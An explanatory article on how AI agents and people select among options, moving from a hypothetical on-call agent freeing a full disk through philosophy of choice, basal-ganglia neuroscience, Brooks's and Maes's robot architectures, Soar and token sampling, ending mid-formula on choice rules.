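# Selection among options in AI decision-making

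## What is selection, and how does it differ from reasoning about options?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Thermostats, trading programs and self-driving cars are all agents. Most agents can take more than one action next, and selection is the step at which an agent settles on one.

Researchers have separated selection from the reasoning before it for decades. Soar, a general architecture for intelligent programs from the 1980s, proposes and ranks possible actions before it picks one. *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* explains that neuroscientists who study choice often use a two-stage model, with valuation followed by action selection. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the division to agents built on language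 models, splitting each cycle of an agent's activity into proposal, evaluation, selection and execution. *Agents in the Large* (2026) still cites both Soar and this scheme as accounts of how agents decide. It is not obvious whether selection is really a separate step or only a name for the end of the reasoning.

### A server with a full disk

Suppose a language-model agent is on call for an online shop, responding to alarms when no engineer is watching. At three in the morning, an alarm goes off because one server's disk is 94 percent full. Once the disk is full, the shop will stop taking orders. The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The software around the model lets it use tools such as a command line. The model writes some reasoning, issues a command, reads the output and repeats these steps.

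An option is any course of action open to the agent at this moment. The agent could compress files, move them to another machine, switch the shop off, do nothing, or take many other actions, but it will consider only a few. Generating candidates means using the alarm and what the agent knows about the server to produce a candidate set, which here has four members: delete old logs (the records that programs keep of their own activity), enlarge the disk, restart the service so that it clears its temporary files, or page an engineer. Later steps can choose only from this set, so the agent can no longer choose to compress the logs, even if that was the best option.

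Evaluation estimates how good each candidate in the set is. The estimate can be a remark ("deleting logs is fastest"), a comparison between two candidates, or a number. A standard numerical estimate is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In symbols, EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o), where a is an action and o ranges over its possible outcomes.

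Let 100 stand for a problem solved at no cost and 0 for no change. Deleting the logs has, say, a 95 percent chance of being worth 100 and a 5 percent chance of being worth −300, because some of the logs might turn out to be the only record of a disputed payment. Its expected value is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−300) = 80. With equally invented figures for the other candidates, the agent has this:

| Candidate | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Expected value |
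|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | 100 (90%) | −50 (10%) | 85 |
| Delete old logs | 100 (95%) | −300 (5%) | 80 |
| Enlarge the disk | 80 (90%) | 0 (10%) | 72 |
| Page an engineer | 50 (100%) | none | 50 |

The restart scores best, but it would interrupt the order system, and the shop has a rule that only a human may approve an interruption. A filter applies rules like this one and removes the candidates that fail, here the restart, before any candidates are compared with each other. Ranking then orders the remaining candidates by score: delete, enlarge, page. Finally, a choice rule turns the evaluated candidates into one selected option. The simplest choice rule is to take the highest score, which here selects deletion. Selection consists of filtering, ranking and applying a choice rule.

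Commitment turns the selected option into a standing plan that guides what the agent does next. If a second alarm about slow pages arrives while the agent is listing the files to delete, a committed agent does not go back to weighing disk sizes. It would have reason to reconsider if it found that a faulty program was writing a gigabyte of new logs every minute. Execution carries out the plan, in this case by running the command that deletes the files. Execution can fail even when the earlier steps succeeded, for instance if the agent lacks permission to delete anything.

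The steps do not always follow this order. Many systems filter out disallowed actions early to avoid scoring them needlessly. In the scheme of Sumers and colleagues, the planning steps can alternate and repeat, and the agent may reject every candidate at the selection step and go back to propose new ones.

Something close to the disk example has happened on real machines. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (Mukkolakkal, 2026) describes an agent that looks after a cluster of search servers. Called in on an 18-hour outage, the agent found host disks 85 percent full, traced the usage to about 350 gigabytes of stale data from an unrelated database, and deleted the data. Disk use fell to 2 percent, and the servers were running again within minutes. This agent also had a filter, a software guard that checked every command and blocked the most destructive ones, such as reformatting a disk. However,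 the published sequence lists no alternatives between finding the stale data and deleting it, so it is hard to tell whether the agent compared deletion with any other option.

The steps are easier to see in a repair system for online services, described in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The system rates every candidate action on three kinds of risk: how widely it might disturb other services, how hard it would be to undo, and how much the system's own predictions disagree about it. It rejects any candidate that exceeds the limit for any of the three, then takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate and carries it out only if that looks better than handing the case to a human. In one test on a payment service, two simpler systems picked a restart that risked corrupting payments in progress. The new system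 rated the restart 0.59 for irreversibility, above the limit of 0.55, and rejected it. It drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

### From a belief to a course of action

By the end of evaluation, the on-call agent has a belief, or something that functions as one, such as that deleting logs is fastest or that deleting logs is worth 80. New evidence can show that this belief is false and correct it. Selection gives the agent a plan to delete the logs, which it can carry out, drop or fail at, but which isn't itself true or false.

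Philosophers make the same distinction for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Practical Reason*, theoretical reasoning changes what a person believes and practical reasoning changes what a person intends. A person's intentions may not match their judgment, as when someone judges that it is time to go back to work but reads a mystery novel for another hour. Someone who has worked out what they ought to do may still have to decide what they will do, although philosophers disagree about whether deciding is itself reasoning.

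Ties show the difference between evaluating options and selecting one. Suppose that deleting the logs and enlarging the disk both score exactly 80. The evaluation is finished and may well be correct, but the agent still has no action to carry out. When two actions tie, or when no action is valid, Soar reaches an "impasse" and creates a subgoal to resolve it. A system that takes the highest score also needs a way to break ties, even if it only flips a coin or takes the first candidate in the list.

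### Testing whether two steps are distinct

A step is functionally distinct if it can be changed, or can fail, while the others stay fixed. Drawing the steps as separate boxes in a diagram does little to show that they are distinct. The test comes from experimental psychology, where Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, used it to divide mental processes into parts. Two processes are separate if each can be changed without changing the other.

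With the restart filtered out, the disk agent can make different choices from the same scores if its choice rule changes. If the rule is to take the highest score, the agent deletes the logs. If the rule is to go from the least drastic candidate to the most drastic and take the first that scores at least 60, the agent passes over the engineer option, which scores 50, and enlarges the disk, which scores 72.

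Now the first rule stays the same, but the scores change. The agent reads a note about payment disputes and raises its estimated chance of destroying a needed record from 5 to 20 percent. Deletion's score drops to 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × (−300) = 20, so enlarging the disk now has the highest score.

Both changes end with a bigger disk, so somebody who watched only the server could not tell which had been made. If the change were a mistake, correcting it would take a new rule in the first case and better information in the second. The selected option depends on the scores in both cases, because a choice rule has no other input. For the test to succeed, the rule has to stay fixed, but the selected option can change.

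In living creatures the separation can be less clean. One of Sternberg's cases is a 1984 experiment by McCarthy and Davison, in which six pigeons pecked one key for a bright light and another for a dim one. On the usual account, a sensory process produces an impression of brightness and a decision process compares it with a cut-off. Changing how the food rewards were divided between the two keys moved the birds' cut-off but did not affect their ability to tell the lights apart. Making the lights more or less alike changed that ability enormously and moved the cut-off only slightly, though a similar study with more uneven rewards found a clearer effect on the cut-off. In earlier experiments, which varied the payoffs for each answer without controlling how the rewards were actually divided, no measure of the cut-off stayed constant when the stimuli changed. Whether the two processes could be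 separated therefore depended a good deal on what the experimenters varied, so failing to separate two steps is weak evidence that they are a single step.

Engineers have an easier time because they can remove a component. Dai and colleagues removed the risk filter from a system tested on 41 services with deliberately injected faults, and the rate of repairs that failed or made matters worse rose from 11.2 to 20.1 percent. When they instead kept the selection machinery but gave it a random cause in place of the true one in 30 percent of incidents, the rate rose to 15.1 percent. Part of the first increase occurred because the system attempted more repairs without its filter, handing only 3.8 percent of decisions to a human, down from 36.5 percent.

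It is harder to tell which step caused a failure when nobody built the steps as separate parts. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put on-call agents in charge of live test systems while a scheduler injected about sixty faults per run. The best method correctly located 49 percent of the faults, but no method repaired more than 2.4 percent while they were active. In one case, the remedy was to roll back a service that was pointing to a bad software version. The coding agent Claude Code identified the right service, then tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a patch that the benchmark's safety layer rejected. It tried the rollback two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to take effect. A different agent, facing the same type of fault in another application, rolled back three minutes after the fault began.

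Tian and colleagues attribute the failure to "inefficient action selection" and delay. That may be right, but an agent can know what is broken without knowing which repair is best. Claude Code may have thought of the rollback only at the end, which would be a failure to generate a candidate, or it may have rated the rollback too low, which would be a failure of evaluation. Selection alone is at fault only if the agent judged the rollback best and did something else. Timing also explains part of the overall gap between 49 and 2.4 percent, since the agents got at most one turn every two minutes and each fault lasted between four and twelve minutes.

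### Functions and modules

A function is a job done in a system. A module, as the term is used here, is a separate part that does the job, such as a block of code or a dedicated network. (Sternberg uses "module" for the separable process itself.) Kersten (2016), in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*, warns psychologists against confusing the two, because the stages their experiments reveal are processes that happen over time, and one piece of machinery may carry out all of them or several pieces may share them.

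A trained policy, which maps situations to actions or to probabilities of actions, is the clearest case of selection without a separate module for it. An engineer could train a small neural network for the on-call job by rewarding it, in simulation, whenever the shop stays up. The network would take in the disk's fill level, its growth rate and the hour, and output probabilities such as 0.7 for deleting logs, 0.2 for enlarging the disk and 0.1 for paging someone. It need not contain a list of candidates or compute an expected value. The system still selects, because one course of action comes out where several were open.

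How far the test can separate that function depends on what the network outputs. If it outputs probabilities and the surrounding software uses them to draw an action at random, an engineer can change this simple choice rule to always take the most probable action, without changing the network. If the network outputs a single action directly, there is no separate rule to change, so changing what it selects means changing the mapping itself.

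Language-model agents are often closer to the trained policy than to the seven steps. In ReAct, a simple and well-known design, the model writes one piece of reasoning and then one action, so there is only one candidate. Sumers and colleagues class ReAct as having no evaluation or selection stage. The same network that writes "deleting logs is fastest" then writes the command, piece by piece, and it could have written a different command.

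A function such as selection can also be spread over several modules, some of them outside the agent. In Dai and colleagues' system, selection requires a risk filter, a ranking and a final gate. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, recommends that the agent propose repairs while the system around it decides which are permitted and when, so that part of selection happens outside the model.

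Suppose an engineer who wants to run the test on a language-model agent adds the instruction "prefer actions that can be undone", and the agent stops deleting logs. The instruction may have changed the choice rule, or it may equally have changed how favourably the model described deletion, since one network both evaluates the options and chooses among them. To find out which, the engineer would have to give the model the same written evaluation each time and vary only what comes after it.

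## Is choosing anything more than judging which option is best?

An engineer who gives a model the same written evaluation each time and varies only what comes next assumes that choosing is a further step after evaluating. Some philosophers have described human action as though there were no such step. Thomas Hobbes compared a person to a pair of scales, where the things in view are the weights and the will is the way the scales tip. On this view, the on-call agent deletes the logs because deletion came out best in its evaluation, and there is no further step that could go well or badly.

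### Holton's dilemma

In *The Act of Choice* (2006), the philosopher Richard Holton argued that choosing is a further step beyond judging which option is best. His course handout *Free Will V* (2009) divides the path from a question to an action into four stages. A person first deliberates, considering the options, their likely consequences and how they fit with what the person wants and already plans. The person then "decides that" one action is best, a judgment that produces a belief. "Deciding to" do the action produces an intention. Finally, the person acts, which includes arranging other actions around the intention. In the terms used for the on-call agent, the first two stages are roughly evaluation, deciding-to is selection, and acting is execution.

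It is hard to say what the third stage, choice, is for. Some philosophers think that to judge an action best is already to be set on doing it. If so, deciding to do something is no different from deciding that it is best, and choice has no separate role. Others think that a person can make the judgment without forming the intention. Choice is then a separate step, but it seems to add only risk. If the person has correctly judged which action is best, choosing that action adds nothing to the judgment, and choosing a different one makes things worse.

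Holton agrees with the philosopher Michael Bratman that intentions are useful, but a mind could form them automatically from its beliefs and desires, so their usefulness does little to show that choosing is more than judging which option is best. The fact that people sometimes have to settle ties isn't enough to show this either, since relying on it risks reducing all choice to something like taking one of two identical tins from a shelf.

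Holton answers that people often choose without first judging which option is best. Suppose a woman has two job offers and must reply by Friday. She may know how to compare them but lack the time, or she may have no idea how to weigh a higher salary against living near her parents. Both jobs look good, and she thinks one is probably better, but she can't tell which. She still deliberates and chooses one, without having judged it the better job. The ability to choose is useful to people because they often can't work out which option is best.

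One objection is that she could fall back on a subjective ranking if she can't get an objective one. Holton replies that she doesn't have a subjective ranking either. This reply works better for people than for many programs. A program that scores every option always has a ranking, however poor the scores are, and needs to choose without one only when two scores tie. A language-model agent that compares options in words can be much closer to the woman's position, because it may produce several points in favour of each option without reaching an overall verdict.

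Another objection appeals to satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough without looking for the best. Perhaps believing that a job is good enough is sufficient to settle which job to take. According to Holton, this belief only makes the job eligible, and several jobs may be eligible. A rule such as "take the first one that is good enough" would pick one out, but the choice would then depend on the rule and the order of the offers as well as the belief.

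If choosing is an act, it also seems to lead to a regress in which a person must choose to choose, and choose to do that, without end. Holton denies that every act requires a prior choice. People do many things automatically, and they don't normally choose to make their choices.

### Hunches and hard choices

Holton also claims that when people do judge an option best, the judgment often comes after the choice. In experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people faced with a row of identical objects tended to judge the right-most one best. Holton thinks it more plausible that they tended to choose it first and then inferred from their choice that it must be the best. Some language models also settle on an answer before they write out the reasoning for it. More often, in Holton's view, choice and judgment develop together. An option appeals to someone, they imagine acting on it,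 and their judgment shifts.

These choices need not be random. Experienced firefighters and nurses often choose well without being able to say how. Holton accepts that an unconscious belief may guide some of these choices, but doubts that such beliefs are usually connected well enough to the rest of a person's thinking to count as a comparison of all the options.

Tillmann Vierkant, another philosopher, accepts that such choices draw on unconscious information but thinks Holton has misdescribed how they feel. In one of Holton's examples, a firefighter sees no reason to leave a house where the fire looks harmless, but strongly senses that he must get out. He leaves, and the house collapses minutes later. The firefighter is following a hunch and doesn't feel that he is picking at random between two equal options. If hunches never reached awareness, people could toss a coin instead and lose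 whatever they had picked up unconsciously. Hard choices are also tiring, whereas picking between two options that seem equal should be as easy as rolling a die. Vierkant concludes that when people choose, they deliberately manage their own thinking, by attending to the question or refusing to reopen it, but don't compare the options on purpose.

This criticism is a little unfair to Holton, who insists in his handout that choosing without a judgment differs from random picking. But it narrows what the act of choice could be. Hall (2023), in *Uncertainty and the act of making a difficult choice*, narrows it further, to the decision to stop deliberating while still uncertain. The reasons for and against each option affect that decision only through how uncertain they leave the person.

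Hall compares this with a cross-Channel swimming relay between Oxford and Cambridge, in which any difference under two minutes counts as a dead heat. The 2014 race was a dead heat, but with a narrower margin, Cambridge would have won with the same times. The margin and the times are separate in the sense used earlier for the disk agent, because changing either one alone can change the result. If human choice works like this, it includes a step distinct from evaluation, but that step can only determine whether there is a winner, not which option it is.

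### Acting against one's better judgment

Holton thinks people can choose even when they have a firm judgment, and so can choose against it. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains that the "better judgment" a weak-willed person defies is only their judgment about which option is better overall, so it need not be wise. Socrates denied that anyone acts against their better judgment.

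In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1969), Donald Davidson found three principles that are each persuasive but seem to contradict one another. In the wording of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Akrasia* (2009), another of Holton's handouts, they come to roughly this:

1. If a person wants to do x more than y, and believes that they are free to do either, they will do x if they intentionally do either.
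2. If a person judges that it would be better to do x than y, they want to do x more than y.
3. Some people intentionally act against their better judgment.

Suppose a man judges that it would be better to stop drinking for the night than to have another glass, and he knows that he can stop. The second principle implies that he wants to stop more than he wants the glass. The first implies that he will stop if he intentionally does either. But he pours the glass, as the third principle allows.

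Davidson kept all three principles by separating two judgments. "All things considered, it is better to stop" states which option a set of reasons supports. "It is better to stop" is an outright judgment, and the second principle covers only outright judgments. The man's drinking is possible because he makes the first judgment without making the second. *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* also describes the principle of continence, which forbids acting on one option while judging, on all the available considerations, that another would be better. The man breaks this principle, so his drinking is irrational.

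In the wine example, something fails while the result of deliberation stays fixed, as the test for a separate step requires. It is harder to say what fails, because the example fits three accounts. Davidson places the failure between two judgments, and the man's action still matches his outright judgment, so this account needs no separate act of choice. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) instead rejects the second principle, which places the failure between judging and wanting. Holton can place it between judging and choosing.

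In many apparent cases of akrasia, people don't act against their judgment, because it has changed by the time they act. Ginet's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a review of Holton's book, describes Holton's view that temptation typically changes what people think best at the moment of acting. The man may have decided at dinner to stop after two glasses and come to think by ten o'clock that a third would do no harm. Holton also calls this weakness of will, since the man has given up a resolution too readily, but it isn't akrasia, because he acted on his new judgment. Holton considers addiction a better source of real examples, because addicts often take a drug that they still judge it would be better to refuse. To use weakness of will as evidence that choosing is a separate step from judging, one would have to know what the person judged at the moment of acting, not only what they had said beforehand.

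### Picking between equal options

Ties between options are a clearer case. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's "Picking and Choosing" (1977) distinguishes choosing from picking. People choose when their selection "is determined by the differences in one's preferences over" the alternatives (quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*). They pick when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives but take one anyway. Ullmann-Margalit's example is a shopper in front of a row of Campbell's soup cans.

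As with the on-call agent's tied scores, something other than the evaluation must determine which can the shopper takes. *The Concept of Picking* describes this picking as a causal process unrelated to reasons. Tossing a coin does not remove the need to pick, because someone still has to decide which can is heads and has no reason to prefer one can over the other.

Picking easily passes the test of separate change. If a shopkeeper moves the cans around, the shopper may leave with a different one, although all the cans are worth as much as before. But this shows very little about the selection step itself, which could be a habit of reaching to the right, as with Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, or the on-call agent's rule of taking the first candidate in the list. Picking therefore shows that selection can't always be the same as evaluation, but not that people have a special faculty for selection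 or that the extra step does anything when one option is clearly best.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, thought that choices similar to picking were very common. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, describes Raz's "basic belief" that people normally find several options supported by reasons, none more strongly than all the others. The options may be equally good, or there may be no way to compare them. Raz concluded that reasons alone can't explain why people do one thing rather than another, so the will must play a part of its own.

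Bridges accepts the basic belief but not the conclusion. If a woman drives downtown to get a haircut, "to get a haircut" may be a complete answer to why she drove. She might also be able to say why she didn't take the train, but her first explanation was not defective without that. Raz wrongly assumed that explaining an action always means explaining why the person preferred it to the alternatives.

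Bridges may well be right about what counts as giving a reason, but that doesn't explain what mechanism produced the choice. Her trip had causes, and some of them led her to take the car rather than the train, whether or not they were among her reasons. An engineer whose agent has deleted the logs will want to know about such causes, especially if the agent's stated reasons would have supported enlarging the disk just as well.

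### A central switch in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for such causes directly. An animal can't flee and feed at once, so its many behavioural systems compete to control its body. In *The Basal Ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) called this the selection problem, which arises when systems compete for a restricted resource, in this case the muscles. They proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, evolved as a central device for resolving such conflicts.

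One argument for a central switch is that it needs fewer connections. If n systems resolve conflicts by each inhibiting all the others, they need n × (n − 1) connections. If each system instead sends one connection to a central switch and receives one back, they need 2n. With 20 systems, that is 380 connections versus 40, and adding another system takes 40 more connections in the first design and two more in the second.

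The basal ganglia hold actions back and release one of them. *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* (Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the output neurons of the basal ganglia are active at rest and inhibit specific motor centres in the midbrain and brainstem. When other neurons silence some of these output neurons, the motor centre they inhibited is free to act. This mechanism is much the same across the vertebrates. It looks like a good candidate for a selector separate from judgement, because in principle the inhibition could become stronger or weaker without changing what the animal perceives or how much it wants each option.

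But the basal ganglia may not select actions alone, and they may also have other functions. Frost-Nylén and colleagues say that the motor areas of the cortex also help to determine which actions occur, and that the functions of the two are intertwined. *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* raises a different problem. Researchers have credited the basal ganglia with many functions, from selecting actions to timing them, but the signals for all of these must pass through a group of output neurons far smaller than the areas that feed into it or the areas it controls. Cells that signal mainly by falling silent also can't carry much information. To explain how so few cells could control so many targets, the paper proposes an account more complicated than a row of brakes, in which the cells' outputs act as building blocks that the targets combine.

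### How options come to mind

Behavioural experiments have found a clear division earlier in the process, between how options come to mind and how people evaluate them. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, ran nine experiments with 3,972 US residents to find out how people come up with a few good options when there are far too many to consider. They found that people draw on a stored estimate of how good each option has generally been, which takes little effort to use. People then think harder about the few options that came to mind and work out how good each would be in the present situation. Someone planning dinner for a vegetarian guest might first think of a roast chicken that guests always like, then reject it.

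The experiments are strong evidence that generating candidates differs from evaluating them, because the two draw on different kinds of value, but they are weaker evidence about selection. "Choosing" in the paper's title covers both working out the values and settling on an option, so the experiments don't show whether settling is a separate step. Generation and evaluation are not perfectly separate either. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* points out that people asked what to do don't list every possible action. They leave out standing on their heads, for example. The options that occur to them may already reflect some evaluation.

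People can also make the final selection without using value. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes a process in which people use value to choose a shortcut, such as always buying the familiar brand, and then let the shortcut select the option. If this is right, a person can keep the same opinion of every brand and still buy something different after learning a new shortcut, because the choice rule is learned and can change separately from the evaluation of the options.

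### The case against a decider

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek doubts that evaluation and selection happen one after the other, as all of this assumes. On his account, the brain begins to prepare several possible actions at the same time, and the preparations compete while information is still coming in. Someone choosing which of two cups to reach for would partly prepare both movements. Evidence that one cup is full would strengthen one preparation and weaken the other until a single movement wins. The same circuits specify the movements and decide between them, so the brain doesn't finish judging before it starts to select.

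Some recent recordings fit this picture. *The brain starts making decisions before a person actually 'thinks' about it* (Brandao, 2026) describes work by Yurii Vlasov and Alex Armstrong of the University of Illinois on signals in early sensory areas that follow the choice as well as the stimulus. Earlier hints of these signals were so weak that scientists could dismiss them as noise from movement. The signals don't show that the sensory areas make the choice, since they may arrive through feedback from elsewhere. SciTechDaily quotes Vlasov on the need to understand such feedback loops. The signals also don't show commitment, which would require that later evidence no longer changes the outcome. Texas Children's Hospital's *Beyond Yes or No* (2026) describes a study of people that found the brain continuously balancing competing goals. Most earlier research had looked at single choices between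 two options.

Thomas James, a cognitive neuroscientist at Indiana University, rejects the idea of a decision stage. James's *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (*Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, 2026) disputes four assumptions about simple decisions: that they pass through discrete stages, that each stage causes the next, that they are voluntary, and that they rely on internal representations of the world. Laboratory tasks make the first two seem more plausible than they are, because if people always see a picture and then press a button, the data will suggest a sequence from sensing to deciding to acting, whether or not the brain works that way. Outside the laboratory, people also act in order to sense. Someone reading a menu makes dozens of eye movements, each selecting one option among many, before deliberately ordering anything.

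James also argues that decisions can't cause actions. On this view, a decision is like an object's centre of gravity, which describes how the object's parts are arranged and can be moved only by moving those parts. Similarly, neural activity causes both the action and the experience of deciding, so the decision seems to have caused the action.

If this second argument works, it applies to more than selection. James also applies it to pain. On his account, stepping on something sharp causes both the pain and the scream, but the pain doesn't cause the scream. The argument also depends on decisions being non-physical. Davidson thought that every mental event is also a physical event, and on that view a decision can cause an action because it is itself an event in the brain.

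The first argument is harder to dismiss, and James supports it with a robot that has two simple reflexes. It turns towards anything its target sensor detects and backs away from anything it bumps into. When the targets sit in alcoves along the walls, the robot starts to follow walls, as if it had worked out a strategy. No part of it represents a wall or decides to follow one. James thinks human behaviour may also look decided when it isn't. However, James limits the argument to simple tasks that don't involve long reasoning, so it doesn't apply to the woman with two job offers.

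### Selection without a separate organ

According to Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, James does not deny that decisions exist, but prefers the term "action selection" for what the brain does. Some such term is still needed to describe the robot. If a target lies just beyond an obstacle, one reflex turns the wheels towards it and the other turns them away. The robot has only one set of wheels, so its circuits have to follow one reflex or combine the two in some proportion. An engineer could change that proportion without changing either sensor. The robot therefore performs selection, although none of its components is a selector.

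Claims that selection comes after evaluation, or that it happens in one part of the brain, are harder to defend. If Cisek is right, there is no fixed moment when evaluation ends and selection begins, and neuroscientists can't study selection by recording from one brain area. A person's memory of having decided also doesn't show that the brain went through a decision stage.

We can test in each system whether selection can change separately from judgment. In a competition like Cisek's, one could try to raise the level of activity a movement needs to win without changing the evidence for each movement. If people then took longer and sometimes reached for the other cup, settling the competition would be distinct from weighing the evidence, even though the same neurons did both. If every way of raising the level also changed the weight of the evidence, the two would be a single process in that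 system.

Holton's central claim, about what people can do, doesn't require a special part of the brain. The woman can accept one of the jobs by Friday without judging it better, whichever neurons are involved. But Holton also holds that her choice normally moves her to act, which contradicts James's claim that decisions cause nothing.

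## How does an agent get from many candidates to one?

An agent with more behaviours than James's wall-following robot needs a way to settle conflicts between them. The simplest way is to fix their order of priority in advance.

### Fixed priorities

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a robot at MIT run by several control systems stacked in layers. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. If the upper layers produce nothing, the robot still avoids obstacles. Most robot builders at the time instead passed information along a chain, from the sensors to a map of the world, then to a plan, then to the motors.

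Each layer consists of small modules joined by wires, and a higher layer takes control by interfering with a lower layer's wires. It can inhibit a module's output, which blocks the output for a set time. It can also suppress a module's input, which replaces the usual signal with another.

Suppose the robot is near a wall. In the bottom layer, a module called Feelforce treats every object the sonar detects as a repelling force and adds up the forces. If the total is large, the Runaway module sends a command to move away. In the second layer, Wander produces a new heading about every ten seconds. Another module, Avoid, combines this heading with the repelling forces and sends the result to the motors, where it replaces Runaway's command.

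Whenever Avoid produces a command, it overrides Wander's because Brooks wired the robot that way, and the robot never compares how good the two commands are. This makes selection fast and predictable, but the designer has to foresee which behaviour should override which. Avoid's command also incorporates Wander's: the robot goes roughly where Wander pointed it and swerves around obstacles on the way. The robot therefore resolves part of the conflict by adding the candidates together instead of choosing one.

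Blending fails when the candidates cancel out. Sonar errors sometimes gave the robot a goal on the far side of a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall then nearly balanced, and Avoid ignored the small remaining force, so the robot stood still. To handle this, Brooks had included a module that detected when the robot had been idle for a few seconds and started a search for a new goal.

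### Competing activation

A fixed order is a poor fit for an agent whose goals change. Pattie Maes, also at MIT, let the order depend on the situation in "How to Do the Right Thing" (1989). Each action in Maes's network has a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, a list of the things it would make true or false, and a level of activation. The network repeats this cycle:

1. An action gains activation if its conditions hold now or if it would achieve a goal. It loses activation if it would undo a goal that the agent has already achieved.
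2. Activation spreads between actions. An action that can't run yet passes some to the actions that would supply its missing conditions, and an action that can run passes some to the actions it would make possible. Actions also inhibit others that would undo their conditions.
3. The network rescales all the levels so that their average stays constant.
4. Of the actions that can run and have reached a threshold, the one with the most activation runs. If there is none, the threshold drops by 10 percent and the cycle starts again.

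The last step is a winner-take-all rule. The strongest action runs, and the others have no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the on-call agent may delete logs only after backing them up. Deletion gains activation from the goal of freeing the disk, but it can't run yet, so it passes activation to the backup, even though the backup achieves none of the agent's goals. After a few cycles the backup runs and then deletion can run, so the agent does both in the right order without containing a plan.

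Maes's network resembles the competition between movements that Cisek proposed for the brain, but it is much easier to test. The threshold is a number in the program, so an engineer can raise it without changing any other source of activation. A higher threshold gives activation more time to spread before anything runs, so the agent acts more slowly and takes more of the consequences into account. But the designer has to tune several such numbers by hand. If the present situation has too much weight relative to the goals, the agent keeps taking whatever opportunity is in front of it.

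### Preferences and impasses

Soar, the architecture from the 1980s, doesn't need a number for each candidate. Its candidate actions are called "operators", and its knowledge consists of rules. In the cycle that *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes, some rules first fill in the description of the situation, others propose and evaluate operators, and Soar selects one. The rules for applying that operator then fire in parallel.

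The evaluations are preferences, which can mark an operator as acceptable, reject it, or rank it above or below another. They can also mark two operators as indifferent, which lets Soar pick either at random. *NL2GenSym* (2025) illustrates this with a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, in which the rules propose filling, emptying and pouring and attach preferences to each.

For the on-call agent, separate rules might propose deleting logs, enlarging the disk and restarting the service. A preference based on the shop's policy on interruptions rejects the restart. If another rule ranks deletion above enlargement, Soar selects deletion. If no rule compares them, Soar has a tie. It then creates a substate, a smaller problem about how to choose between the two, and runs the same cycle inside it. Soar doesn't choose at random here, because lacking a comparison is different from judging that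 either option will do. In the substate, the agent might check whether copies of the logs exist. If it finds that one log is the only record of a payment, it can return the preference "enlarging is better than deleting", which breaks the tie.

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists four kinds of impasse: a tie, a conflict, a rejection and a missing choice. A conflict would arise if one rule ranked deletion above enlargement and another did the reverse. Soar records which kind of impasse it has reached, so the agent can look for new options when a choice is missing and for differences between its existing options when they tie.

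Soar also learns from impasses. According to *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, it stores the result of each substate as a new rule, called a chunk, which applies directly in similar situations. The next time the disk fills up with unique records, the agent prefers the larger disk at once. A preference that first required extra reasoning during selection now comes from ordinary evaluation, so the boundary between the two steps can move as an agent gains experience.

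### Sampling an action as text

A language-model agent has none of this machinery unless an engineer adds it. The network reads the text so far and outputs a score for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. After perhaps twenty rounds, the text contains a command. An ordinary program called a parser finds the command, checks its form and passes it to the right tool. If the command is malformed, the parser returns an error message and the model tries again.

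An agent chooses a command through many small selections between tokens, and one of them may decide which action it takes. Once the model has written "delete", the remaining tokens mostly determine which files to delete. The probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

An agent's choice can depend on how many ways an action can be worded. Suppose the model would write each of three commands for deleting logs with probability 0.2, and the only command for enlarging the disk with probability 0.4. An agent that samples according to these probabilities deletes logs 60 percent of the time, while one that takes the most probable command always enlarges the disk. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model labelled options and reading the probability of each label, but an agent at a command line has no such list.

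### From scores to a choice

Whether the candidates are tokens or repairs, something has to turn their scores into one choice. Let Q(a) be the agent's score for option a, and let C be the candidate set after filtering. The simplest rule takes the maximum:

a* = argmax Q(a), for a in C

"Argmax" means the option with the highest score, not the score itself. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all doesn't change which option is chosen. If the scores contain errors, picking the highest tends to favour options whose scores are too high.

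Satisficing needs a threshold θ and an order of search:

take the first a in C for which Q(a) ≥ θ

This rule led the on-call agent to enlarge the disk when it considered the least drastic candidates first. The rule saves effort because the agent can stop scoring as soon as one candidate passes.

Given the same scores and order, both rules make the same choice every time. That is a problem for an agent that learns by trial and error, since an option that did badly on its first try may never get a second. The epsilon-greedy rule adds some random exploration:

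with probability 1 − ε, take argmax Q(a); with probability ε, draw any a in C, all equally likely

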